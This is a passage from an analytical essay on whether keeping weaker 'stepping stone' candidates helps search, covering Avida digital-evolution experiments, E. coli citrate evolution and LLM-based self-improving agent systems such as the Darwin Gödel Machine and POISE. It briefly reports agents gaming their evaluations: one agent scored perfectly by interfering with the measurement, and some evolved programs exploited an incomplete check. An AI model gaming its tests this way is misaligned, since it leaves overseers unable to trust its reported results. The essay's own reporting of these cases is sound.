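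They ran the same check on all 23 successful populations. In five, the mutation just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, undoing it destroyed EQU. So in at least 13% of the successes, the first program to perform EQU depended on a mutation that had lowered fitness. The true share could be higher, because they checked only the last mutation before EQU in each lineage.

### Why both sides can cite it

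Supporters of stepping stones can point to a control experiment in which only EQU earned a reward. None of the 50 populations evolved EQU, although they produced more genotypes on average than the populations with all nine rewards (21.5 million versus 12.2 million).

A designer would also have had trouble listing the required steps. Lenski and colleagues tried all 36 ways of leaving one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded, with ten populations for each. EQU still evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, and at least once under each reward scheme. Each simpler function was missing from the parent of at least one of the 23 original EQU programs, so none was essential. The successful lineages took between 51 and 721 steps to reach EQU, although 16 mutations would have been enough in principle.

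Defenders of the score can reply that the populations succeeded because simpler functions earned partial rewards, and that 93 of the 111 steps in the detailed case did not lower the score. The experiment also used no archive. The harmful mutant at step 110 had to survive only long enough to reproduce, and a population of 3,600 competing programs will carry some harmful mutations by chance.

The number of worse ancestors also depends on which score we use. The lineage has 18 if we count all nine rewards, but none if we count only EQU, because every ancestor before step 111 scored zero. Of the 23 mutations that completed EQU, 20 also caused the loss of at least one simpler function. The experiment is strong evidence for stepping stones that are useful for something other than the final goal. It is weaker evidence for harmful stepping stones, because it shows that three particular programs needed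 them but not that their populations would have failed to evolve EQU without them.

### Banning harmful mutations

Arthur Covert, then a doctoral student, asked what would happen to whole populations if no harmful mutation could occur. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) reports the main results, and *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010) gives an earlier and fuller account.

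He again used Avida, running 50 populations per condition, each with up to 10,000 programs, for about 45,000 generations. Before a mutated offspring entered the population, the software ran it on a separate virtual processor and compared its fitness with its parent's. If the mutation was harmful, the software either undid it or replaced it with another random mutation.

Undoing mutations reduces the supply of new variants, while replacing them raises the share of lethal ones. Covert therefore tried five versions of the ban, including one that also replaced lethal mutations and two that still allowed fitness losses of less than 1%. Populations under all five versions ended with significantly lower fitness than unrestricted populations. Banning only lethal mutations made no significant difference, which suggests that interfering with mutations did not by itself lower fitness.

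However, every version of the ban had at least one population that did as well as the best unrestricted population. Routes without harmful steps existed, but evolution found them less often. In the 2013 paper, the benefit of harmful mutations shrank or disappeared when the mutation rate was much higher or much lower, but it persisted when programs could exchange genetic material.

#### Which harmful mutations mattered

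To find the mutations responsible, Covert next traced the lineage of the genotype that was most common at the end of each unrestricted run and checked whether later mutations had made any harmful ones beneficial.

| Mutations on the lineages of 50 unrestricted populations | Number |
|---|---|
| All mutations | 22,263 |
| Lowered fitness when they appeared | 1,746 |
| Lowered fitness by more than 1% | 626 |
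| Later became beneficial, in a program fitter than the original parent | 106 |
| Of these, still present at the end | 36 |
| Of these, gave a significant advantage when Covert reran evolution | 11 |

To get the last figure, he started 20 new populations from the program with the harmful mutation and 20 from its parent, and banned all further harmful mutations in both groups. If the harmful mutation had survived only by luck, the parent's populations should have done at least as well, since they started with higher fitness.

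In one of the 36 cases, the mutation had lowered fitness by 9%. A later mutation produced EQU and raised fitness eightfold, but without the earlier one it would have cut fitness by 99%. All 20 populations that started with the harmful mutation evolved EQU, and none of the 20 that started from its parent did. Covert then ran 20 more populations from the parent, this time without a ban. Thirteen evolved EQU, all through a harmful mutation, but only nine by the original route. Some harmful mutation therefore seems to have been necessary to reach EQU from that parent, though not that particular one.

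Across all 36 cases, the harmful mutation gave a significant advantage in 11 and a significant disadvantage in none. In six of those 11, final fitness was at least ten times higher with the mutation than without it. Covert later wrote that these 11 mutations were necessary for the populations' continued evolution. This claim is slightly stronger than the paired reruns support, because the parent had no access to other harmful mutations that might have worked equally well.

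In one of the remaining 25 cases, two mutations together produced EQU, and they could occur in either order. One order began with a loss of about 4% and the other with a neutral step. When Covert reran evolution 50 times from the parent with all mutations allowed, 21 populations took the neutral order, 19 took the harmful one, and nine found EQU in other ways. Someone who saw only one of those 19 lineages would find a worse ancestor immediately before a major improvement, and might wrongly conclude that the search had needed it.

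Eleven out of 626 is a small share, but it probably understates how often harmful mutations helped. Covert did not rerun the 70 that became beneficial and later disappeared from the lineage, and his method could miss longer combinations. The ban on harmful mutations is better evidence of their overall importance, because populations under it usually ended up worse.

### The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

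Living organisms are harder to study this way, but Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli* comes close. It began in 1988 with twelve identical populations in a solution that contained citrate and a little glucose. One of the traits that define the species is its inability to feed on citrate when oxygen is present (Blount, 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia*).

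After about 15 years and more than 30,000 generations, one population evolved the ability. The laboratory had frozen samples throughout, so the researchers could examine the ancestors. According to National Geographic's *The Birth of the New, The Rewiring of the Old*, Zachary Blount and his colleagues found that a tiny fraction of the bacteria from around generation 31,000 could grow on citrate, but only very slowly. Over the next couple of thousand generations, their descendants improved enough to take over the flask.

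The researchers also restarted evolution from cells frozen at various times before the ability to use citrate appeared. Some were more likely than others to evolve it again. None of these ancestors could use citrate, so they would all have scored the same for growth on it, but earlier mutations had brought some closer to evolving the ability. Lenski told The Scientist, in *Evolution loves history*, that the findings were perhaps the most rigorous demonstration of the role of "historical contingency" in evolution, meaning that what a population can evolve depends on its history.

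Contingency does not imply that the earlier mutations were harmful. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* uses the word for mutations whose benefit depends on earlier *adaptive* ones, and mentions Lenski's experiment as a source of a well-studied example. An enabling mutation may have spread because it helped the bacteria in some other way. Natural selection would then have kept the stepping stone without an archive, since only the researchers could use the frozen samples.

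A decade after the discovery, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) noted in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that nobody had fully identified the earlier genetic or ecological events that led to the trait, or explained why only one of the twelve populations had evolved it after 30 years. They attribute the trait's rarity partly to timing, because the population had to keep its capacity for this change until competition eased. The citrate case therefore supports the claim that a valuable ancestor can look ordinary, but it doesn't establish that the ancestor was worse.

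### A search for training algorithms

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE, a system in which a language model invents, programs and tests new ways to train other language models. POISE is closer to research, where someone proposes a change for a reason, than the evolution of programs or bacteria is.

The search began with GRPO, a standard training algorithm. GRPO has a model answer each problem several times, gives each answer a reward, and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. POISE used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to propose changes to this procedure. It used each new algorithm to train the same small model on 5,000 mathematics problems. The algorithm's overall score was a weighted average of the model's results on six sets of test problems.

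POISE evaluated 64 algorithms, including GRPO itself, and archived each one with its code, results, parentage and a written analysis of what went right or wrong. The best algorithm raised the overall score from 47.8 to 52.5, and one of its ancestors was among the weaker algorithms in the search.

| Algorithm on the winning line | Overall score | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.8 | Starting point |
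| RF-GRPO | 48.1 | Limited the size of updates and gave partial credit for format |
| BN-GRPO | 44.2 | Scaled rewards by their spread across the whole batch of problems |
| AV-GRPO | 50.9 | Scaled rewards within each problem again and penalised bad format more strictly |
| VM-AV-GRPO | 52.5 | Left badly formatted answers out of the averages |

A greedy search would not have built on BN-GRPO. In the round where POISE chose BN-GRPO as a parent, it also chose an algorithm that scored 47.3, whose descendants never scored above 48.4.

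#### Predicting a parent's descendants

POISE ranked possible parents by the sum of four quantities: the candidate's overall score, its strength on different combinations of tests, how different it was from the others, and a prediction of how much its descendants would improve on it. POISE chose BN-GRPO because overall score was only one part of this sum.

To make that prediction, the system needed past examples of good parents. Xia and colleagues defined the gain from a parent d as the average, over its best K descendants, of

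γ^depth × tanh[(U(c) − U(d))/β].

Here U is the overall score, c is a descendant, and depth is the number of generations between c and its ancestor. The discount γ makes distant descendants count for less. Because tanh never exceeds 1, it keeps very large improvements from dominating. β determines how large an improvement must be to approach that limit.

Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.9, β is 5 and only the best descendant counts. BN-GRPO scored 44.2 and its best descendant, its grandchild VM-AV-GRPO, scored 52.5, so BN-GRPO's gain is 0.81 × tanh(8.3/5), or about 0.75. AV-GRPO scored 50.9 and its best descendant is the same algorithm, which is its child, so AV-GRPO's gain is 0.9 × tanh(1.6/5), or about 0.28. BN-GRPO is therefore the better parent by this measure, despite its lower score.

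A statistical model called a Gaussian process then estimated the gain for other candidates from their recorded features, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. POISE gave a bonus to candidates with more uncertain estimates, which made them more likely to become parents.

A weakness of the definition is that it measures improvement from the parent's own score. If a good algorithm scores low through bad luck, its descendants will seem to improve on it a great deal even if they are no better than it really was. The separate term for overall score works against this bias, but the predictor can still learn to favour unlucky candidates.

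#### How often weak parents paid off

POISE made 63 choices of parent, three in each of the 21 rounds that Xia and colleagues could compare. In 62 of them, the parent had descendants they could observe, and in 43 of those at least one descendant beat the parent. The median gain over the 62 was 2.6 points. In 33 choices, the parent scored below GRPO, and 27 of these eventually led to an algorithm that scored above GRPO. A parent that POISE picked in several rounds is counted each time.

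Xia and colleagues say the results support keeping parents for their future promise, but they call the results "retrospective rather than controlled causal evidence". Some simple calculations show why that caution is justified.

### Why a dip can mislead

#### The best of many descendants

A parent's best descendant can outscore it by chance, because the parent has one score and the best descendant's is the highest of several. Suppose parents and descendants were equally good on average and their scores varied independently at random. A parent with n descendants would then have the highest score in the group with probability 1/(n + 1), so at least one descendant would beat it with probability n/(n + 1), which is 67% for two descendants and 75% for three. The POISE figure is 43 out of 62, or 69%.

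We can check the weak parents in a similar way. Of the 33 weak parents, 27 (82%) had at least one descendant that scored above GRPO. Among all 63 new algorithms, about 24 (38%) did. If every descendant had that 38% chance regardless of its parent, a parent with three descendants would have a 76% chance of at least one success, and a parent with four would have 85%. A parent chosen early in the search could easily have had that many descendants, so both results are roughly what we would expect if the choice of parent made no difference.

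Comparing parents from the same round is fairer. In 11 of the 21 rounds, the parent with the best eventual descendant was not the one with the highest score. With three parents per round, this would happen in 14 rounds on average if scores were useless, so it isn't evidence against relying on scores. In pairwise comparisons, the lower-scoring parent led to the better descendant in 26 of 50 pairs, or about half.

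So a parent's score was at best a weak guide to its descendants. But POISE had selected these parents partly for their predicted promise, so a low scorer among them usually had something else in its favour. The algorithms it never chose might have been much less productive as parents.

Covert's reruns avoid the problem by starting 20 populations from the harmful mutant and 20 from its parent, so both get the same number of attempts. Lenski and colleagues also avoid it when they undo one mutation in one program, because that test involves no descendants.

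#### Noisy scores

Random variation in scores can produce dips where quality never fell. Suppose a lineage has five equally good algorithms whose scores differ only by luck, and we are looking at it because the last one scored highest. The other four scores can come in 24 orders, and only one order rises all the way, so the lineage contains a dip in the other 23.

Avida is almost free of this problem. The software can calculate how fast a program will copy itself, so a recorded drop in fitness is a real drop. Chance still affects which programs survive, so Covert needed 20 reruns on each side.

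The POISE scores are much more vulnerable to chance. Xia and colleagues give one score for each algorithm, and two of the six tests are sets of 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Each AIME problem is worth two-thirds of a point in the overall score. BN-GRPO scored 3.9 points less than its parent, and 3.3 of those points came from solving five fewer AIME problems out of 60. The drop may well be real, but we would need several training runs of each algorithm to be confident of that.

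#### Winners picked in hindsight

We know about BN-GRPO and the mutation at step 110 because of what came after them. A fair judgement of worse ancestors would also count the far more numerous harmful changes that led to no later improvement. Most mutations in Avida are harmful or neutral, but fewer than 8% of the mutations in Covert's winning lineages lowered fitness.

Covert's ban is the best answer to this problem because it compares whole populations regardless of outcome. His paired reruns solve only part of it. They correct for luck after each mutation, but he chose the 36 mutations because they had already turned out well. The citrate reruns have the same limitation, because researchers knew which population had succeeded before they went back to its ancestors. POISE has one main search and no comparison search that had to discard its low scorers.

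#### Ancestors that were not needed

BN-GRPO is part of the winning lineage, but its formulas give some reason to doubt that the lineage needed it. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group of answers to one problem. BN-GRPO's main innovation was to use the spread across the whole batch instead. AV-GRPO used the square root of the mean squared reward minus the squared mean reward. Xia and colleagues call this analytic-variance scaling, but it is another way of writing the standard deviation within the group. AV-GRPO therefore seems to have returned to GRPO's scaling, apart from a minimum value, and its gains may come more from the stricter format penalty and other changes introduced with it.

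If that is right, the successful descendant no longer had the feature that set its worse ancestor apart. In the Avida case, by contrast, the harmful mutation stayed in the program and EQU depended on it. BN-GRPO may still have been useful, because its written analysis reported that scaling across the batch weakened the signal from rare correct answers, and the next proposal was meant to fix that. In that case, the search needed the record of the failure, but not necessarily the failed algorithm as a parent.

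An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Starting from RF-GRPO, the system could propose new algorithms under three conditions: with BN-GRPO as a parent, with only its written analysis in the archive, and with neither. Each condition would need many attempts and repeated training runs. Xia and colleagues note that every candidate requires full training and testing, which limited how many controlled follow-up trials they could run. Covert could rerun evolution thousands of times because his organisms were only 50 instructions long.

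## Does an archive beat spending the same budget on the best candidate?

Researchers can test whether a search needs its weaker candidates by stopping it from building on them and seeing how far it gets with the same budget. Covert ran a similar test on digital organisms by banning harmful mutations. Several groups have since run comparable tests on AI systems that write and improve programs.

How much an archive appears to help depends heavily on what it is compared with. A search without an archive might return to the original candidate every time, build on the newest candidate even if it is worse, or build on the best one so far. The third is the most relevant comparison because people who favor selecting by score recommend it, but many studies compare the archive with a weaker alternative.

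### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs can't be obtained in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model, instructions, and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent rewrites the code around the language model, which stays the same throughout.

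1. The system draws a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. If the child can still edit code, it goes into the archive whatever its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

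The system favours parents with high scores and few children. If α is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is the number of its working children, the agent's weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth of them has a weight of about 0.047, so the system is over ten times less likely to choose it. But once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.5/11, or about 0.045, and an untried weak agent becomes slightly more likely to be the next parent. The weight never reaches zero, although the system stops using any agent with a perfect score. (The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later variant, judges agents by their descendants instead.)

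Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 steps, with one new agent per step, on two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problem reports from Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. They also ran three reduced versions of the system.

| Version | Which agent it builds on | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
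| Full system | Any stored agent, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best only | The highest scorer so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement | Any stored agent, but the original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Latest only | The newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, models from 2024 and early 2025, so the differences between versions matter more here than the scores.

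Zhang and colleagues describe the latest-only version as the one without open-ended exploration. It has no archive, but it also doesn't select agents by score. If an agent makes a harmful edit and can still edit code, every later agent inherits the damage. Only 32.5% of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system.

The best-only version restores selection, and that alone recovers 16.7 points of the 27-point gap between latest-only and the full system on SWE-bench, and 16 points of the 24-point gap on Polyglot. So roughly two-thirds of the archive's apparent benefit comes from not losing the best agent. The remaining 10.3 and 8 points are a better estimate of what the wider choice of parents added.

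Even that difference may not be due to weak parents. The best-only version reuses the same parent until something beats it, while the full system spreads its attempts over many agents. The full system might have done just as well by rotating among only its five best agents.

The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two dips, at steps 4 and 56, where an agent scored below its parent but its descendants later beat every earlier agent. A best-only search would not have built on either of these lower-scoring agents. But most agents attempted at most 60 tasks, so each task counted for at least 1.7 points, and a small dip could easily be bad luck.

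#### How firm the numbers are

Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The best-only result of 30.0% is far below that, which is encouraging for the archive. But a search that commits to one early winner may vary much more from run to run, and we can't estimate that variation from one result. The 38.0% and 30.0% scores also come from only 50 tasks, so they differ by four tasks.

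The budgets were equal in steps but not in money. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for either the latest-only version or the version without self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues give no figure for the best-only version. The full run cost more partly because it found better agents, which tend to use more computation, and because the system tests promising agents on more tasks. For the same money, the latest-only version could have taken roughly twice as many steps. It had made so little progress by step 80 that the extra steps probably wouldn't have let it catch up, but the best-only version might have closed some of the gap with more steps.

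In a separate trial with a different goal, one agent earned a perfect score by interfering with the measurement instead of solving the problem. An archive can therefore also keep agents that only look better and build new ones from them.

### More runs, but the easier opponent

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extended the system beyond coding and ran each version five times. The original system used a fixed procedure, designed for coding, to propose improvements. A hyperagent can also rewrite that procedure, because the procedure is part of the same program.

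The hyperagents worked on two tasks. In one, they predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, they wrote reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. Each run had 100 steps, and the final scores come from test tasks not used in the search. The table gives medians, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Task | Starting agent | With archive | Without archive |
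|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) |
| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

The differences are large and statistically significant. But the version without an archive also lacks selection, because each new agent automatically replaces the previous one.

In the paper-review experiment, the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because its language model knew nothing about papers. The confidence interval implies that at least one run without an archive got past the format problem and reached about 0.56, while the typical run ended at zero. A search that kept its best agent would have kept the correct format once it found it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a search should not throw away working agents, but little evidence about whether it should also keep poor ones.

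### Useful finds stuck in separate branches

An archive can hold a useful discovery for a long time without the search using it. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) examined nine tools that agents had invented and that raised scores. The best agent from a system modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine had five of them. Other agents in the archive had worked on the remaining four in separate branches, but each agent learned only from its own history.

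Weng and colleagues propose an alternative in which two parents at a time pool their records, including past edits, failed attempts and test results. Each parent then produces a child using everything in the pool. The best agent from this system had eight of the nine tools. It drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with nine in the other system, and solved 71.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 56.7%, and 88.3% of the Polyglot tasks, against 68.3%.

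This comparison is fairer on cost than the 2025 one, because both systems generated the same number of agents and a SWE-bench run cost about $13,000 with either. But pooling the records may not account for the whole gain, because the systems also chose parents differently. The group system ranks agents by their score multiplied by the square root of their novelty.

Both systems keep an archive, so the result doesn't show whether an archive beats building on the best. It suggests that storing an agent as a possible parent is a rather inefficient way to preserve its discoveries. A search could build only on its best agent and still read the records of all the others. The same possibility came up with POISE, where a weak algorithm's written analysis may have been more useful than the algorithm itself.

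### Searching for programs

Language models have also made it practical to search for programs that solve a fixed problem. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve, which extended the approach to algorithms and software for computer hardware. AlphaEvolve is not public, so outside researchers mostly use open systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

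OpenEvolve is essentially MAP-Elites with a language model making the changes. According to *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), it keeps several populations, each with its own grid of cells. It draws a parent program from one grid and gives it to the model along with three to five other programs that score well or add variety. The model edits the parent, and the new program competes for its cell as in standard MAP-Elites.

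When a system like this makes a discovery, the archive may be the reason, but the model might also have written the same program without an archive if someone had prompted it enough times.

#### Asking again and again

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested that possibility on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. They gave each method $20 per problem and compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler procedures. The first samples many programs independently from the model and keeps the best one. The second works in rounds, prompting the model with a random selection of programs from the previous round that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

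| Compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent requests | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Random programs from the previous round | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the simple methods are competitive. This seems right for the method that works in rounds, but slightly overstated for independent requests, which lost on five problems and won on two. They could run ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so they could have missed a moderate advantage for either side.

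The method that works in rounds gives some support to each side of the stepping-stone debate. It builds on programs without regard to their scores, yet it did about as well as a system that selects parents carefully, which suggests that building on low scorers does not hurt much. But it also has no long-term archive, and this didn't seem to worsen its results.

Other choices made a bigger difference than the search method. On one problem, where lower numbers are better, all the methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also mattered. In packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

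The same pattern appeared when the task was to design a procedure for answering competition mathematics questions. After three evaluations each, ShinkaEvolve's design appeared to perform differently from the one found by independent requests. After ten, the estimated probability that ShinkaEvolve's was better was 0.49. Both did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. When scores are noisy, a search tends to select candidates that scored well by luck, and an archive does not prevent this.

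#### When building on earlier work helps

Other experiments found a clear advantage for evolution over repeated prompting. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared the two on writing control programs for mobile networks, with ten runs of 64 proposals for each configuration. The evolutionary versions kept improving as they used more proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few.

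Yang and Shi (2026) ran the largest controlled comparison in *Lineage Is Memory*, with 1,750 preregistered runs. A language model revised a prompt or short program after seeing some of the cases that the prompt or program got wrong. The model always revised the original in one condition and the best version so far in the other, with the same number of evaluations in both.

Revising the best version raised accuracy by an average of 0.238, on a scale from 0 to 1, across seven tasks. With a different model, the gain was 0.222 across five tasks. The advantage remained even when the model that always revised the original received a summary of all the errors and the model that revised the best version received only four of them.

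These results are compatible with those of Gideoni and colleagues because the tasks are so different. A program for a mathematical problem can run a long numerical search of its own, so one lucky request may produce something close to the best achievable answer. In most of Yang and Shi's tasks, the starting prompt or program left out rules or category names that the model could learn only from its errors and could not guess all at once. Yang and Shi acknowledge that this setup favours methods that accumulate what they learn.

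The best-only rule, which keeps one current candidate and discards every revision that fails to beat it, performed best in the experiment. A search can therefore accumulate knowledge very effectively without keeping weaker candidates, at least for a while.

The runs were short, with 8 evaluations for prompts and 12 for programs. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) compared three ways of choosing a parent in longer searches. Hill climbing, which builds on the best program, started strongly but soon levelled off. Weighted sampling from stored programs kept improving and ended ahead of both hill climbing and a baseline that always used the original program as the parent.

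These results suggest that building on the best candidate works better with a small budget and that an archive becomes worthwhile as the budget grows. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this pattern, since its best-only version trailed after 80 steps. So does the trap function, where the archive lost to blind guessing on short strings but beat it easily on long ones. I would not put much weight on the exact crossover point, because no experiment here compares both methods on the same tasks from a handful of evaluations to hundreds.

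#### The ranking changes with the budget

Comparing methods at only one budget can easily make the wrong one look best. Oved and colleagues tested three evolutionary methods, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. They ran each method 40 times on each task, with 200 steps per run, and used the records to calculate the expected result for any smaller number of runs or steps.

On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud computing centres, EvoX came last when each method had one run and first when each had 40, while OpenEvolve fell from second place to last. The best way to divide a budget also differed between methods. With about 800 proposals for a scheduling problem called PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps.

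This is a problem for most of the evidence in this section, because almost every comparison between an archive and its alternatives used a single budget. Oved and colleagues do not provide the missing evidence. Their three main methods are all evolutionary, and they include repeated requests without evolution only as a reference line. Some of their highest scores also came from programs that exploited an incomplete check, so those scores are unsuitable for judging search methods.

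In other areas, researchers have not run even the simplest comparison. Yang and Shi cite their own audit of 27 systems that improve recommendation and ranking software. None had been compared with a random search, or with a search that always returns to the original, on the same budget.

### How improvements thin out

If an archive helps mainly in long searches, its value depends on how much improvement is left by then. Chi, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Frontier-Eng* on 47 engineering tasks, such as charging a battery quickly without damaging it or reducing the weight of a steel tower. They ran OpenEvolve on each task for 500 steps and recorded every step at which the best score rose.

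All 47 searches found at least one improvement, and the median was seven. The frequency of improvements fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far. At that rate, a search would find about as many improvements between steps 50 and 500 as between steps 5 and 50. The improvements also got smaller, with the k-th roughly 1/k as large as the first.

It would be natural to read this as a property of evolutionary search, but independent guessing produces the same frequencies. If someone makes t independent guesses, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one sets a new record is 1/t. Over 500 guesses, the expected number of records is

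1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500 ≈ 6.8,

if the first guess already beats the starting design. That is very close to the median of seven. It doesn't follow that OpenEvolve was merely guessing, since its improvements may have been much larger than guessing would have produced. But the number and timing of improvements provide no evidence that the search was building on its earlier finds.

A second experiment by Chi and colleagues is more informative. On ten of the tasks, they divided 256 steps among 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 separate runs and kept the best result. They scaled each task's scores so that the best result was 1.

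| Separate runs | Steps per run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.91 |

If the guesses were independent, the division would make no difference, because every case would have 256 guesses. The drop to 0.91 therefore suggests that the longer runs benefited from their earlier work. The benefit was modest, and most of it was already present after 64 steps.

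Chi and colleagues conclude that depth matters more than the number of runs. Oved and colleagues found the opposite with the same search system on PRISM, using a different language model, so which matters more probably depends on the task. The short runs also had archives, so the experiment compares continuing a search with restarting it, and a best-only search might have shown the same pattern.

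### What the proofs cover

Experiments with language models are expensive and noisy. Mathematical proofs avoid both problems but cover much simpler searches. The most relevant proofs are by Qian and colleagues, who compared MAP-Elites with a population of the same size ranked only by score. They studied set cover and the problem of choosing at most k of n items to maximize the value of the chosen set.

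The items have roughly diminishing returns, meaning that an item adds less to a large set than to a small one. Sensor placement is a typical case, because a new sensor adds less when others already cover the area. MAP-Elites has one cell for each set size and keeps the most valuable set in each.

With strictly diminishing returns, the argument runs as follows. Let V be the value of the best possible set of k items. Whatever set the search has reached, at least one single item would close 1/k or more of the remaining gap to V. If the search starts from the empty set, which is worth nothing, and makes k such additions, the gap that remains is at most

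(1 − 1/k)ᵏ × V,

which is less than V/e. The final set is therefore worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible one.

The search still has to find each addition by chance. With C cells, it picks the right parent with probability 1/C. If it then switches each of the n items in or out with probability 1/n, the chance that it adds the right item and changes nothing else is at least 1/(en). One addition therefore takes at most e × n × C attempts on average. For 10 items out of 100, with 11 cells, this bound is about 3,000 attempts per addition and 30,000 in total, compared with about 17 trillion possible sets of ten.

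Qian and colleagues prove that the score-only population takes exponential expected time on some instances of the same problem. The small sets in the archive are stepping stones because the search needs them to build good large sets one item at a time, even though they score lower than larger sets and would lose to them in open competition.

The proofs assume conditions that are hard to meet in practice. The cells have to match the structure of the problem, as cells based on the number of chosen items do here. The scores have to be exact, but an AI agent's score can change from one test to the next. And as with set cover, the instances on which the score-only population fails are worst cases.

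The proofs show that MAP-Elites can arrive at a good step-by-step method that nobody programmed into it, while a population ranked only by score can fail to. They do not show that an archive beats every method that concentrates on one candidate, because textbook methods achieve the same kind of guarantee on both problems without an archive. These methods keep a single partial solution and always extend it. For choosing items, the method starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the item that increases the value most. For set cover, it repeatedly adds the set that covers the most new elements for its weight.

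### A comparison that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would change only the rule for choosing which candidates to build on. Every version would use the same language model, starting candidate, instructions and tests, and would have the same amount of money to spend on proposals and testing combined. Comparing five rules would be enough to separate the explanations that existing studies mix together.

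| Rule for choosing a parent | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Always the original candidate | Whether building on earlier work helps at all |
| Always the best so far | How far a search gets without weaker parents |
| The best so far, with access to the records of all the others | Whether the information in an archive is enough |
| One of the five best | Whether it helps to spread attempts over several good parents |
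| Any stored candidate, with better ones more likely | Whether weaker parents add anything further |

The researchers would need to choose the tasks beforehand and test the final candidates on different tasks. If they recorded every step, as Oved and colleagues did, they could compare the rules at many budgets without extra runs. Some tasks should be long enough for the best-only search to level off.

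The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance threshold, an experimenter needs about 15.7 × σ²/δ² runs per rule, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If the difference is 8 points, as on Polyglot, and the standard deviation is also 8 points, that is 16 runs per rule. If the standard deviation were only 2.3 points, as Zhang and colleagues found for the full Darwin Gödel Machine, a few runs per rule would be enough.

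Running each of the five rules sixteen times would be affordable on the cheaper tasks. Zhang and colleagues estimated that testing one agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost about $5, so testing all 80 agents in a run would cost at most $400. Testing for the whole comparison would cost at most $32,000, plus the cost of the edits. Their single run on SWE-bench cost $22,000.

The comparison between the last two rules in the table matters most for the stepping-stone argument. If drawing on any stored candidate beats drawing on the five best, and the gap widens as the budget grows, weaker candidates are worth keeping. If the two rules do equally well at every budget, a search needs only a few good parents to choose from.

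## Can a useful stepping stone be recognised before it pays off?

A search that could recognise good stepping stones early would need to store little else. Stanley and Lehman doubt that anyone can do this for an ambitious goal, so they advise collecting whatever is new or interesting. Other researchers think a search can at least estimate a candidate's promise. To do this, POISE used a statistical model of earlier parents, and a system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine used the performance of the candidate's descendants.

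### Judging an agent by its descendants

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine grows an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code, but it chooses parents differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents that score well on programming tests. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that rewriting an agent is a programming task, so agents that program better should also be better at improving themselves.

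Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, dispute the assumption that an agent's test score predicts how good its successors will be. An agent can solve many test problems and still produce poor successors, while a weaker agent may start a line that keeps improving. Wang and colleagues call this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch. They therefore pick parents by how well the agent and its descendants perform as a group.

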